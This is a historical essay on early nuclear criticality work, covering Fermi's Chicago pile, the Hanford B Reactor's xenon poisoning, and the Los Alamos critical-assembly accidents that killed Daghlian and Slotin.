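Uranium emits a few neutrons on its own because its nuclei occasionally split spontaneously. In a pile below critical, each of these neutrons starts a chain that dies out after an average total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, where k is now the value for the actual pile, including leakage. That is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. As k approaches 1, the count rises without limit and its reciprocal falls to zero.

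In an approach to critical, experimenters add material in steps, measure the neutrons at each step, and plot the reciprocal of the count. The reciprocal reaches zero where the count would become infinite, and it is easier to extend a falling line to zero than to judge that point from a steepening curve. The experimenters can therefore estimate the critical point while they are still well short of it.

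Fermi's group had to allow for the pile's growing size, because the count at the center rises with the square of the radius even in a lattice with an infinite k of exactly 1. They therefore divided R², the square of the pile's effective radius in centimeters, by A, the count per minute from an indium foil at the center. If R²/A had stayed constant as the pile grew, further stacking would never have made it critical. If R²/A fell, the pile would become critical at the size where R²/A reached zero.

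Each night the crews left a foil near the center of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. A boron trifluoride counter in a slot near the bottom kept a continuous record between these measurements and could set off an alarm. Well before the layer at which they expected the pile to become critical, the crews put cadmium strips into slots to absorb neutrons. They removed the strips once a day, with precautions, to take a reading.

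The count at the center rose from 42 a minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54. Fermi published twelve such readings and a curve through them. The predictions in the last column below come from drawing a straight line through two of his readings and extending it to zero, and are not Fermi's own.

| Layers | R²/A at each | Fall per layer | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 19 | 390, 320 | 17.5 | 37 |
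| 29 and 33 | 229, 178 | 12.8 | 47 |
| 45 and 47 | 70, 52 | 9.0 | 53 |
| 51 and 54 | 25, 9.5 | 5.2 | 56 |

In the first row, R²/A falls by 70 in four layers, or 17.5 per layer. At that rate it would fall the remaining 320 in another 18 layers, which puts the critical point at layer 37, but it was actually at about layer 56. Anyone who trusted this early extrapolation would have become cautious about 19 layers too soon and lost only time.

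The early estimates erred on the safe side because the real curve flattens out, so a straight line drawn early reaches zero too soon. The curve probably flattens because the upper layers were made of poorer material and lay farther from the center, where extra uranium has less effect. The method does not guarantee a curve of that shape. One pair of neighboring readings, from layers 19 and 23, errs on the unsafe side and gives a critical layer of 68. A 3% error in one foil count would be enough to move that prediction from 68 to 56.

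A bad prediction at layer 23 did no harm, because the next readings corrected it long before the pile was near critical. From layer 41 on, extrapolating from any two neighboring readings puts the critical layer between 53 and 56. The crews worked around the clock from 16 November to 1 December, according to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, which works out to three or four layers a day. At that pace, one foil reading a night was frequent enough, but one every ten layers would not have been.

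The measurement also requires waiting, because a pile close to critical takes a long time to settle. A count taken too early is too low, which makes its reciprocal too high and the critical point seem farther off than it is. Leaving the foils in overnight also helped reduce this error.

### How good the forecast was

The builders had planned a sphere of about 75 layers, with the best graphite and the uranium metal at the center, where neutrons are most plentiful. They stopped at 57 layers, about one layer past critical, and the finished pile was a flattened sphere. According to Smyth, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height predicted by the most cautious estimates.

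Most of that difference was deliberate. The group wanted to be certain of success, so they planned for more material than they expected to need. They even built the pile inside a square balloon of rubberized cloth so that they could pump out the air if its nitrogen absorbed too many neutrons, but they never had to.

Some of the difference was error. Fermi calculated an average k of about 1.054 for the infinite lattice from the size at which the pile actually went critical, and concluded that the exponential piles had given values 0.003 or 0.004 too low. The patent's explanation, that untested graphite in the outer part was purer than expected, can hardly account for much of the difference. By the weighting in Fermi's report, the lattices outside the AGOT region contributed only about 7% of the average. Their k would have had to be about 1.08 to account for the whole difference, which is higher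 than that of the metal lattice at the center.

An error of 0.003 or 0.004 in a k of 1.054 is an excellent result for 1942. Whether it was good enough depends on what the group wanted to know:

| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Excess of k over 1 that the lattice offered | 0.054 |
| Gap between critical and prompt critical | 0.0065 |
| Error in k from the exponential piles | 0.003 to 0.004 |
| Excess at which the finished pile ran | 0.0006 |

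The error was negligible for predicting whether a pile would work, but it was large for deciding at which layer to stop. It was five or six times the excess k at which the pile ran, and about half the gap between critical and prompt critical. It was also in the dangerous direction, since the true k was higher than the plans assumed.

The generous design had the same drawback. If the crews had completed a sphere as wide as the pile already was, its k with every strip removed would have been about 1.009, which is past prompt critical. This is a rough estimate from Fermi's figures that treats the material as uniform. The extra material ensured success, but safety depended on leaving it unused, and the group could determine when to stop only from the readings.

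One purpose of the experiment was to measure k more exactly. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the laboratory's plan in October 1942 was for Fermi to determine the precise value of k with a small pile before engineers designed larger ones.

### Two minutes or two seconds

With all the cadmium removed, the finished pile had a k of about 1.0006. How fast its power rose at that value depended on delayed neutrons.

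Without them, the time for the power to grow by a factor of e would be the average life of a neutron divided by the excess. Neutrons live longer in a graphite pile than in most reactors. If AGOT absorbs with a cross section of 5 millibarns, the wartime value, a slow neutron zigzags for about 25 meters through it before a nucleus absorbs it. At 2.2 kilometers a second, that takes about 11 thousandths of a second. In the pile, uranium took 87% of the slow neutrons and graphite only 13%, which shortens the average life to about 13% of 11, or 1.4 thousandths of a second. Then

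0.0014 / 0.0006 = about 2.4 seconds

With delayed neutrons, as long as the excess is well inside the gap, the time is approximately

T = τ(β − ρ)/ρ

where β is the delayed share, 0.0065, ρ is the reactivity, 0.0006, and τ is the average delay. Depending on how one averages the different groups of delayed neutrons, τ is between 10 and 12.6 seconds, and T is between 98 and 124 seconds.

Fermi measured a reactor period of about two minutes, meaning the power took that long to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). At that rate, the power would have risen 9% in the ten seconds an operator might take to react. Without delayed neutrons, it would have risen about 60-fold in the same time.

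Accounts of the pile disagree about its doubling time. Fermi reported a "relaxation time" of about two minutes and also wrote that the intensity doubled about every minute. These figures roughly agree if the relaxation time is the time to grow by a factor of e, which is 1.4 times the doubling time. Smyth, however, explained relaxation time as the time to double, and a reader who applies that definition to Fermi's figure will think the intensity took two minutes to double, when it took about one.

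Besides delayed neutrons, the pile's small excess and its graphite kept it slow. At an excess of 0.0006, even without delayed neutrons, the growth time would have been 2.4 seconds, long enough for the automatic safety rods, which took about two seconds to go in. No mistake with the rods could have raised the excess further, because k was 1.0006 with all of them out. Only adding material could have done that. In the imaginary full sphere, with k at 1.009, the long life of neutrons in graphite would have stretched the growth time to roughly half a second, while a pile with shorter-lived neutrons would have run away much faster.

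### Cadmium strips, automatic rods and an axe

The pile had no cooling system or radiation shield. Almost all of its safety equipment was for putting neutron absorbers into it.

The simplest controls were cadmium strips that the crews pushed in and out by hand. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile below critical, even if someone forgot to insert the others. The operators also kept two safety rods outside the pile while it ran. An electrically operated catch held each rod back against the pull of a weight, which was 100 pounds on the more elaborate of the two. If the current failed, the catch released and the weight pulled the rod in.

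Three detectors, each with its own relay, monitored the neutron level. All the relays were on one circuit, which the builders labeled "SCRAM", and a break anywhere in it sent in every rod. The boron steel regulating rod took 20 seconds to go in because electric motors drove it. Another circuit prevented anyone from pulling out the more elaborate safety rod unless the neutron level was low.

*Manhattan's critical moment*, in the University of Chicago Magazine, describes ten hand-operated rods, but this looks like a misreading of the ten slots described in Fermi's report. Three of those slots held the regulating and safety rods, and the rest were free for experiments.

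For the first run the group added cruder safety measures. The fullest account is in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which reprints a 1946 history by two public information officers, based on interviews with more than a dozen witnesses. A weighted emergency rod called "Zip" hung from a rope tied to the balcony, and Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope. Three men on a platform above the pile were ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. *Chicago Pile-1* (Steeves, 2022) repeats their nickname, "suicide squad". Fermi's technical report mentions neither the axe nor the solution. He did describe the men with the solution in a 1952 newspaper article, where he also wrote that Walter Zinn, who led one of the construction crews, held the rope for the emergency rod.

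All of these devices relied on the well-established fact that cadmium and boron absorb slow neutrons. They would have worked whatever made the power rise, as long as it rose slowly enough. They also had different triggers: a detector, a power failure, a man at a switch, and a man with an axe. The cadmium solution would have worked even if every rod had jammed.

In their appendix to Fermi's report, the engineers who designed the controls wrote that their "initial lack of knowledge" about the pile had led them to prepare a rather elaborate system. Experience showed that they could simplify it. Holding the power steady by hand was so easy that operators seldom used the automatic regulator. They only had to move a rod a centimeter or two now and then, mainly to make up for changes in atmospheric pressure, which altered the amount of nitrogen in the pile.

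The equipment had minor faults. The safety rods stopped hard enough to disturb the regulating rod's settings, and some detectors gave readings that were not proportional to the neutron level. The group had expected the pile to be harder to control than it was and had spent their effort accordingly.

### The decision to build in the city

The pile was supposed to be built in the Argonne Forest, a preserve nearly 30 miles southwest of Chicago, according to Argonne National Laboratory. In late October 1942, the construction workers there went on strike. Fermi then suggested to Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago project, that they could do the experiment safely in a squash court under the university's abandoned football stands.

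Compton checked and agreed with Fermi's calculation that the reaction would take some minutes to double in power. UChicago News, citing Compton's memoir, recounts that he did not ask the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, for permission. Compton reasoned that Hutchins, a lawyer by training, could not judge the hazard himself and would have had to say no, which Compton believed was the wrong answer.

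Compton also didn't tell General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army's bomb program, or the committee that oversaw the scientific work. According to Atomic Archive, they were alarmed when they found out. Groves and a group of scientists including Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy themselves that the experiment posed little danger and rested on sound theory.

The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, however, called it a gamble to run "a possibly catastrophic experiment" in such a crowded area, as quoted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*.

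Compton's argument was sound only if the excess stayed small, because the doubling time depends on the excess. The calculation could not ensure that. The crews had to stop at the right layer, which they could find only by measuring. With those measurements, the cadmium and the low power, the chance of a runaway was small. But if the group had overlooked something, the forest would have provided some protection that the city did not. Compton gave up that protection to save a few weeks in what he believed was a race with Germany. He also made the choice for the people of Chicago without consulting anyone who answered for them. The later review found his judgment correct, but he went ahead before it was done.

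### The runs of 2 and 12 December

Herbert Anderson's crew laid the last layer on the evening of 1 December. Anderson and Zinn took readings and were sure the pile would go critical if they removed the cadmium rods. They had agreed not to start it without Fermi, so they locked the rods in place and waited until morning.

The next day Fermi approached the critical point again, this time by withdrawing a rod instead of adding layers. The physicist George Weil pulled out the last cadmium rod a foot or half a foot at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and then leveled off, because the pile was still below critical and each chain reaction died out. According to the 1946 account, Fermi pointed beforehand to where the pen would level off on the chart, and he was right each time.

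Yudkowsky and Soares are right about Fermi's mastery that morning. But the group had been taking measurements on the pile for two weeks by then, and Fermi based each prediction on the readings from the previous step.

At 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile with a loud crash because somebody had set its trip level too low. Fermi sent the group to lunch. Weil resumed withdrawing the control rod in the afternoon. At about half past three he pulled it out one more foot, and the neutron count kept climbing. Fermi calculated the rate of rise several times on a slide rule, found it constant, and announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

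Sources disagree about what ended the run. In the familiar version, which the U.S. Department of Energy reprints, the pile ran for 28 minutes until Fermi called "Zip in" at 3:53 p.m. and Zinn released the emergency rod. In his own report, Fermi wrote that the group let the power rise to about half a watt, when the automatic safety device operated and the safety rods stopped the reaction. The report is better evidence because Fermi wrote it for colleagues who had been there and it describes the trace from the automatic recorder, while the familiar version depends on what people remembered four years later. The morning's false alarm may have left them with the impression that the automatic rod had already operated and was no longer involved. If the report is right, the first reactor shut down automatically at a power level its builders had set beforehand.

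On 12 December the group ran the pile at about 200 watts for roughly 45 minutes. They could easily have gone higher, but the pile had no shield, and the radiation would have endangered people outside. They measured 50 milliroentgens a minute beside the pile (the roentgen is a unit of exposure to gamma rays and X-rays) and a thousandth of that on the nearest sidewalk.

Early in 1943 Fermi's team took the pile apart and rebuilt it at the Argonne site, behind five feet of concrete. They now had better values of k for each combination of materials, and the second pile went critical closer to its calculated size than the first had. According to Fermi's patent, it went critical just above layer 50, and they then added layers of plain graphite to reflect neutrons back in. The power doubled in 33 seconds at layer 52, in 19 seconds at layer 53, and in 12.5 seconds at layer 54, where they stopped.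 A doubling time of 12.5 seconds corresponds to an excess of about 0.0025, four times that of the first pile and more than a third of the way to prompt critical.

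## The Hanford B Reactor: an unpredicted poison and the spare fuel tubes

Fermi's pile never ran above about 200 watts in Chicago. The US Army needed plutonium for its bomb program. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and making enough of it required a reactor more than a million times as powerful as Fermi's. The chemical company DuPont built one at Hanford, in the Washington State desert, and rated it at 250 megawatts. According to *Seven Decades Past, A New Dawn* (Davis, 2014), construction took eleven months.

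The largest reactor before the B Reactor, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, produced about one megawatt. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norman Hilberry's Interview (1965)*, Hilberry, who had stood by with the axe in Chicago, compares the jump to Hanford to going from a toy motor to the generator of a power station. Breaking the circuit of a toy motor makes a small spark, but the same effect in a big generator is a serious problem. Engineers had enlarged generators in modest steps and solved such problems as they appeared, whereas Hanford's builders skipped the intermediate steps.

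The physicist Eugene Wigner and his group in Chicago designed the reactor as a block of graphite with aluminum tubes through it. The tubes held slugs of uranium sealed in aluminum cans, and river water flowed past the slugs to cool them. Alvin Weinberg, who kept track of k for the group, recalls in *Alvin M. Weinberg's Interview*, from the same museum, that k would have been about 1.08 at best. The coolant, cans and impurities absorb neutrons and might bring it down to 1.01. The group thought that 1,500 tubes, arranged as a cylinder lying on its side, would be enough, but DuPont built the reactor with 2,004.

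### The start-up of September 1944

Fermi loaded the first slug on 13 September. Over the next two weeks the crew added fuel and took measurements, as they had in Chicago. The reactor became critical with fuel in about 900 tubes. Sorensen, in a history of early thorium research, reports that Fermi's group had predicted the amount of uranium needed to within 1%.

Just after midnight on 27 September the operators began to raise the power. It soon passed that of any earlier reactor, but after about three hours, according to Atomic Archive's *Pile Operation*, it began to fall. The operators withdrew the control rods further and further to compensate. John Marshall, the physicist on the four-to-midnight shift, arrived just as they ran out of rod to withdraw and the reaction died. In *John Marshall's Interview*, also from the museum, he puts the power that day at only 10 megawatts. (Atomic Archive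 dates the shutdown to the evening of the 28th, but Sorensen and Marshall both place it on the first day.)

Marshall and the chief operator looked for a water leak or a loss of the helium that filled the graphite in place of air. Others suspected sabotage. Hilberry remembers staff taking scrapings from inside the tubes and rushing them to a laboratory to check for boron. None of these searches found anything.

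On the next shift another physicist, probably George Weil, wanted to know how far below critical the reactor was. He put in an indium foil to count neutrons and had the rods withdrawn, and the reaction started again. On Thursday the power climbed back to its earlier level and then fell again.

### From iodine to xenon

The cause was xenon-135, a fission product. Engineers call such a neutron absorber a poison. It forms and disappears in these steps:

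1. About 6% of fissions lead to iodine-135, which absorbs few neutrons.
2. Iodine-135 decays into xenon-135, with a half-life that the European Nuclear Society's *xenon poisoning* gives as 6.6 hours.
3. Xenon-135 either decays, with a half-life of about 9 hours, or absorbs a neutron first. Both events turn it into a nucleus that absorbs very little.

Xenon-135 has an absorption cross section of about 3 million barns, which Sorensen calculates is some 4,900 times that of uranium-235. But in a reactor at low power, xenon absorbs few neutrons, because most of it decays before it can absorb one.

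A rough estimate shows how much the power matters. At 250 megawatts, the B Reactor used up about 300 grams of uranium-235 a day, or one atom in 5,000. A xenon-135 nucleus, being 4,900 times as absorbent, would have waited about a day on average for a neutron. But xenon-135 nuclei last only about 13 hours on average, so about a third of them absorbed a neutron before decaying. At a tenth of the power, the wait would be ten times as long. With fuel in all 2,004 tubes, the steady effect would be approximately:

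| Power (megawatts) | Average wait for a neutron | Xenon nuclei that absorb one before decaying | Loss of reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 days | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 25 days | 2% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 18% | 0.4% |
| 250 | 1 day | 36% | 0.9% |

During the first run, fewer than half the tubes held fuel, so the same power required about twice as many neutrons around each nucleus. At 10 megawatts, the poison would eventually have reduced reactivity by about 0.1%. This was enough to stop the reaction because the crew had loaded only slightly more fuel than the reactor needed to go critical.

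After a reactor shuts down from high power, the amount of xenon rises for several hours before falling, because iodine keeps decaying into xenon while few neutrons are left to destroy it. This effect also contributed to the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

### Reading two half-lives from the control rods

John Wheeler, a theoretical physicist on loan from the Chicago project to DuPont, was at a laboratory miles from the reactor when he heard that it had shut down and then recovered. In Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems. Fermi's agreement*, he explains how he reasoned from the timing.

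The recovery ruled out a permanent poison, such as a crust of boron on the tubes. The poison was disappearing on its own over a matter of hours, so it was probably radioactive. The slow start of the decline suggested that fission produced a harmless parent nucleus, which took hours to decay into the poison. If fission had produced the poison directly, its amount would have risen fastest at the beginning, but the losses were small for the first few hours and then grew faster.

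The difference is large, as a calculation with modern half-lives shows. It assumes steady running at low power:

| Hours after start-up | Share of the final amount of poison, if fission made it directly | Share of the final amount, if it came from iodine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 3% |
| 6 | 36% | 10% |
| 12 | 60% | 29% |
| 24 | 84% | 62% |

The positions of the control rods showed how much reactivity the operators had needed to replace at each hour, which gave them a record of the losses. Wheeler picked three parent-and-daughter pairs from a chart of known nuclei. In *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, describes how three small groups each calculated the curve for one pair. His group, which had iodine and xenon, was so slow that the others finished first and came to help. The iodine-xenon curve matched the recorded losses.

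Marshall remembers Fermi and the physicist Leona Marshall reaching the same answer independently. By that afternoon Fermi had formulas to predict the reactivity at any power. He was annoyed that nobody had called him during the night, because he could have solved it before Wheeler arrived.

One of the two half-lives had been published four years earlier, in 1940, when Emilio Segrè and Chien-Shiung Wu reported a xenon activity with a half-life of 9.4 hours. Wu assigned it to xenon-135 later that year, according to the FRIB Nuclear Data Group's *Discovery of Nuclides Project*. Nobody had measured how strongly xenon-135 absorbed neutrons.

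### What Wheeler had looked for

Wheeler's job at DuPont was to think of things that could go wrong. In *John Wheeler's Interview (1965)*, he says he had lost count of the memoranda he had written on possible radioactive poisons. Before the start-up he had also calculated how strong a poison the reactor could tolerate. According to Babcock, a single fission product would cause serious trouble only if its cross section exceeded about 150,000 barns. The largest known cross section was about 50,000 barns, so the reactor seemed to have a safety factor of three. Xenon-135's cross section turned out to be about twenty times the limit.

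Hilberry says that Wheeler worried most about samarium, another fission product, and did not anticipate xenon. Weinberg recalls that Wheeler had gone through the fission products and that one of them could in theory be a poison, but he calls it "a sheer fluke" that xenon was one. The physicists knew what to look for and how large its cross section had to be to matter, but, as with carbon, they had to measure the actual cross section.

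Wheeler and Babcock went to Oak Ridge to see whether the reactivity of the reactor there changed after it started up or shut down. The operators had not calibrated their instruments for this, so the visit produced nothing. Babcock believed he had the rank to insist on a proper measurement, but he did not want to make enemies of people he had to work with. Forty years later he still didn't know whether he had been right not to insist. Leona Marshall says in the museum's *The Control Room* that the Oak Ridge reactor had shown signs of abnormal behavior that might have meant a poison, though nobody could prove it.

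The heavy-water pile run by Walter Zinn's group at Argonne offered a second chance to find the effect before Hanford started up. After the Hanford shutdown, the group ran the pile at high power to look for it, and within twelve hours Zinn reported that he was highly confident xenon was the cause. Sorensen writes that General Groves was displeased because he had ordered the pile run around the clock to detect such problems. The physicists therefore lacked measurements more than theory, and they already had a machine that could have provided them.

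### Who ordered 2,004 tubes

Participants credit at least four people with the extra tubes. Wheeler names George Graves, DuPont's assistant technical director, who kept a book of possible crises and asked people every week what they were doing to prevent them. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff, 2004) credits Hood Worthington, who led the design work, with adding a third to the capacity, as chemical engineers normally did. Roger Rohrbacher, a Hanford veteran, repeats a story that Crawford Greenewalt, the technical director, asked Groves who would be blamed if the plant failed, and got 500 tubes. Hilberry attributes DuPont's caution to Wheeler's worries.

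Babcock gives the most detailed account. He and Wheeler wrote a letter recommending the change, and on a Saturday afternoon, with Greenewalt away, he and Graves met two men from the manufacturing division. The shield blocks were about to leave the factory, and a construction crew at Hanford could not have drilled more holes in them. Babcock spoke for about twenty minutes. He remembers basing his argument on design changes, not fission products. The designers kept adding instrument holes, larger safety rods and slightly more aluminum. Every change reduced reactivity a little, and the reactor had only about 2% to spare in total. Extra tubes would provide a reserve for whatever came up. The factory estimated a delay of a week, and manufacturing agreed to the change.

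Babcock was in the room, and his account is compatible with most of the others. Graves backed the change, Wheeler urged it, and Worthington may well have set a general rule about spare capacity. The Greenewalt story is the hardest to reconcile with Babcock's account, and Rohrbacher presents it only as a story.

Accounts also differ on how strongly the physicists objected. Atomic Archive's *Xenon Poisoning* mentions scientists who complained of DuPont's "excessive caution". Weinberg says his group thought the extra tubes unnecessary but "did not make a big fuss about it". Walter Simon, the plant manager, found the scientists much more willing to take risks than DuPont. In *Walter Simon's Interview*, he says that if DuPont was asked for a two-story building, it would put in enough steel for four. Babcock's account does not fit the usual story of careful engineers overruling careless physicists.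 In it, DuPont's own manufacturing people resisted the tubes because they did not want to lose a week, while Wheeler, a theoretical physicist, pushed for them.

### A reactor with 1,500 tubes

Bankoff overstates the danger in writing that the reactor could have been inoperable if the poison had built up faster than fuel could overcome it. The amount of xenon depends on the power, so a reactor with any spare reactivity can run at some power. Even with about 900 tubes, the B Reactor ran steadily at around 3 megawatts.

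Weinberg later estimated that 1,500 tubes would have allowed about 200 megawatts. Babcock thought the reactor would have reached no more than 100 at first, though he was open to being persuaded that it could have reached 200. At 100 megawatts, the plant would have made about 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of 250. With all 2,004 tubes loaded, the reactor reached about 200 megawatts, and then 250 as neutrons gradually destroyed the boron and other impurities in the graphite. Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945. The spare tubes prevented a delay that would have mattered a great deal in wartime, but the project would have survived without them.

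This case supports the engineering position well. The spare tubes covered a loss that nobody had identified, and the argument for installing them did not depend on identifying it. But the engineers also relied heavily on theory. The tubes were useful because the physicists could work out within a day or so that the fault was a poison, that its amount would level off, and that more fuel would overcome it. If the trouble had been a water leak, loading more fuel would have been the wrong response. Supporters of the understanding-first position can fairly point out that DuPont had people who knew what kinds of failure were possible and could recognize this one from a curve.

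### An error in the other direction

Xenon stopped the reaction, so the operators had time to think and nobody was in danger. Extra fuel can only raise reactivity, so it would not have helped if the physicists had overlooked something that made k higher than they expected (their estimates of k in Chicago had been slightly too low). The design had at least one hazard of that kind, since losing cooling water would have increased reactivity, as in the later RBMK.

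The reactor had other margins against such errors. Calculations had called for about three control rods, and DuPont installed nine. Another 29 safety rods hung above the graphite, ready to drop in two or three seconds.

The extra control rods proved as necessary as the extra tubes. Once the crew had loaded enough fuel to run at full power with xenon present, the reactor had far too much fuel whenever the xenon was absent, as it was at the first start and after any long shutdown. Three rods could not have held the reactor safely in that state. By the estimate above, the absence of xenon raised reactivity by about 0.9%, which is more than the gap between critical and prompt critical.

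## Critical experiments by hand at Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946

The plutonium from Hanford went to Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico. Physicists there had to find out when an assembly of plutonium or enriched uranium would become critical. They did much of this work by hand, standing next to the material. Two of them received fatal doses of radiation from the same piece of plutonium, one in August 1945 and the other in May 1946.

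### Why calculation was not enough

In the laboratory's introductory lectures of 1943, the physicist Robert Serber said the staff would eventually have to determine critical amounts by actual test. Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*. Nobody yet knew how many neutrons plutonium releases per fission, or how many uranium-235 releases when a fast neutron splits it. Most measurements used tiny samples, often a few milligrams. Theorists also could not make accurate calculations for assemblies that combined several materials in awkward shapes.

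The theorists needed the experiments to check their methods. Otto Frisch, who led the group working on critical assemblies, described this in a 1969 talk reprinted in *Critical Assemblies* (Kimpland, Grove and colleagues, 2021). The first enriched uranium arrived as a compound that was useless for a bomb. The theorists calculated when it should become critical, Frisch's group measured when it did, and the difference showed how far the calculations were off and in which direction. One surprise was that a material used as a reflector, a layer that sends escaping neutrons back into the assembly, added a substantial number of neutrons of its own.

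The experimenters approached critical as Fermi had in Chicago, by adding material in steps and extrapolating from the neutron counts. In Fermi's pile, a neutron took more than a thousandth of a second to cause the next fission, but in the assemblies that Frisch's group built from the uranium compound, it took between about 1 and 20 microseconds. The gap between critical and prompt critical is also about a third as wide for plutonium as for uranium-235.

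The experimenter's body also reflected neutrons back into the assembly. Malenfant (1996), in *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents*, notes that the last of the wartime-style assemblies was extremely sensitive to the position of hands and body.

### The Dragon

One experiment went past prompt critical on purpose. In October 1944 Frisch proposed to show that prompt neutrons alone could sustain a chain reaction, which no reactor had yet done. He would drop a slug of the uranium compound through a hole in a stack of the same material. The stack would be below critical on its own and prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second before gravity carried the slug out. Frisch was told that Fermi nodded with pleasure at the proposal and that the physicist Richard Feynman compared it to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon.

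*Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Frisch, 1945), the original report, describes the group's careful preparation. They could not calibrate the machine in the state they wanted to reach, because a stack held in that state would have blown up in a fraction of a second. Instead, they measured k with the slug fixed in less reactive positions and extrapolated. They assumed that the effects of different adjustments were additive, and checked this as far as they safely could.

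They also found that if the slug shifted sideways in its guides, k could change by about 0.1%, enough to greatly change the size of a burst. They tilted the whole tower slightly so that the slug always slid down the same side, and this cut the uncertainty to about 0.01%.

The operators worked about 40 feet away, behind five feet of concrete and earth. They kept part of the stack lowered in a "safety box" while they hoisted the slug. Until the operator pressed a button called HWG, for "Here We Go", the likely mistakes would only make the slug fall before the box was up. The group expected that a slug stuck in the middle would cause an explosion equal to a few ounces of high explosive, and thought the wall would protect them if they then left quickly.

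The bursts largely agreed with theory. In the strongest ones, the number of neutrons grew by a factor of up to a million million, and power peaked at about 20,000 kilowatts, a hundred thousand times the highest power of the Chicago pile. Frisch's group calculated the average time from one fission to the next in three ways:

| Method | Time between fissions (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Shape of the burst | 1.3 |
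| Size of the burst | 1.6 |
| Separate measurement below critical | 1.5 |

Frisch warned against reading too much into this agreement. All three figures relied on the same assumed share of delayed neutrons, so an error there would have shifted them all. The agreement was also weaker for the variation between bursts. Bursts vary at random because each grows from a few neutrons, and a source about nine times as strong should have reduced the mean-square variation ninefold. It fell only fourfold, and Frisch suspected that small changes in the slug's path caused the difference.

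The group made the bursts larger by dropping the slug two or three times within minutes, so that delayed neutrons from one burst helped start the next. On 11 February 1945 a burst heated the material until it blistered and swelled. The expansion lowered k, and the machine could produce no more bursts.

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) lists this burst as a criticality accident, which is an unintended chain reaction in fissile material (material that can sustain such a reaction). Hutchinson and colleagues point out that the case is doubtful because the group meant to go past prompt critical, and only the size of the burst was unexpected.

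Accounts differ on whether Frisch's experiment exposed anyone to radiation. McLaughlin and colleagues report that it did not. A later talk by Malenfant, in *Criticality Safety*, describes two oversized bursts in which the slug swelled and stuck, exposing people to about 25 rad, a dose with no lasting effects. Frisch's report mentions a stuck slug only as something that might have happened. It is better evidence on whether the slug stuck, because he wrote it within months of the experiment.

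### The leaking box

The next accident happened on 6 June 1945, when water leaked into a plastic box in which experimenters had stacked enriched uranium. They had put the box in a tank and were letting in water to see when the assembly would become critical. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, it did so before the water had covered the box. There was no scram device, and the drain valve was 15 feet from the inlet valve. The reaction lasted 5 or 10 seconds and heated the uranium by more than 200°C on average. Two people received about 66 rad each and a third about 7.

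The box was not watertight. Water had probably seeped in between the pieces of uranium, where it slowed neutrons much more effectively than it did outside. Later calculations showed that this raised k by 0.02 to 0.04, or three to six times the gap between critical and prompt critical. The experimenters knew that water would raise k, which was the effect they were testing, but they did not know where the water was and had no quick way to stop the reaction if it got between the pieces.

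### Harry Daghlian, 21 August 1945

Harry Daghlian had worked on the Dragon. On the night of 21 August he was working alone, with only a security guard nearby, to finish an experiment from earlier in the day. He was stacking reflector blocks around a plutonium core and listening to neutron counters. As he moved the last block over the stack, the counters showed that it would take the assembly past critical. When he began to withdraw his hand, the block slipped and fell onto the stack.

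The assembly went past prompt critical and produced a burst of about 10¹⁶ fissions. Daghlian pushed the block off and took the stack apart. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate his dose at 510 rem. The rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm, and without treatment, roughly half of the people who receive 400 to 500 rem over the whole body die. Daghlian died about four weeks later. The guard received about 50 rem.

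It is unclear whether Daghlian broke a rule. Frisch, who had been his group leader, said in 1969 that working alone at night "was breaking the rules". Malenfant writes that the laboratory banned solo work on hazardous experiments only after the accident. Both may be right if the rule was informal before August and the laboratory made it a formal procedure afterwards. Either way, a second person could have told Daghlian to stop for the night but could hardly have caught the block.

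### Louis Slotin, 21 May 1946

Louis Slotin, another member of the Dragon group, took over the critical assembly work from Frisch. Frisch recalled Slotin saying that Fermi had warned him he had perhaps an even chance of surviving the job. The warning shook Slotin, but he carried on.

The best account of Slotin's accident is a memorandum the physicist Raemer Schreiber wrote a week later, which Malenfant reprints. Schreiber and a colleague had come to the laboratory's site in Pajarito Canyon to check parts for atomic tests planned for that summer. Another physicist, Alvin Graves, was going to run experiments while Slotin was away and asked him to demonstrate a critical assembly. Slotin first said he didn't have the right materials, but then remembered the plutonium cores that were there for the tests and said he could do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if Slotin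 was going to do it in two minutes but would stay if he took half an hour.

Slotin set up his counters and began lowering a reflector shell over the core. One edge of the shell was already down, and he held up the other with the tip of a screwdriver. Schreiber had gone back to his own work across the room, expecting a slow approach to critical. Two or three minutes after Slotin started, Schreiber turned at a noise or a sudden movement, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. The screwdriver had slipped and the shell had dropped. Slotin flipped it off within a fraction of a second.

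The burst was about a third the size of Daghlian's. McLaughlin and colleagues estimate that Slotin received about 2,100 rem. He died nine days later. The other seven people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem. According to the Nuclear Museum, the exposure may have contributed to some of their deaths years later. After Slotin's death, people began calling the plutonium the "demon core" because it had also killed Daghlian.

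Schreiber also analyzed the causes, in an account that Malenfant reproduces. Schreiber did not think Slotin was criminally negligent. The counters were running, the observers had agreed by their silence, and Slotin had put in wedges to catch the shell if it slipped, although they failed. The existing rules "were nominally complied with". But Schreiber thought that Slotin had worked too fast and had not rehearsed the movements without the plutonium, and that people with no part in the experiment should have left the room.

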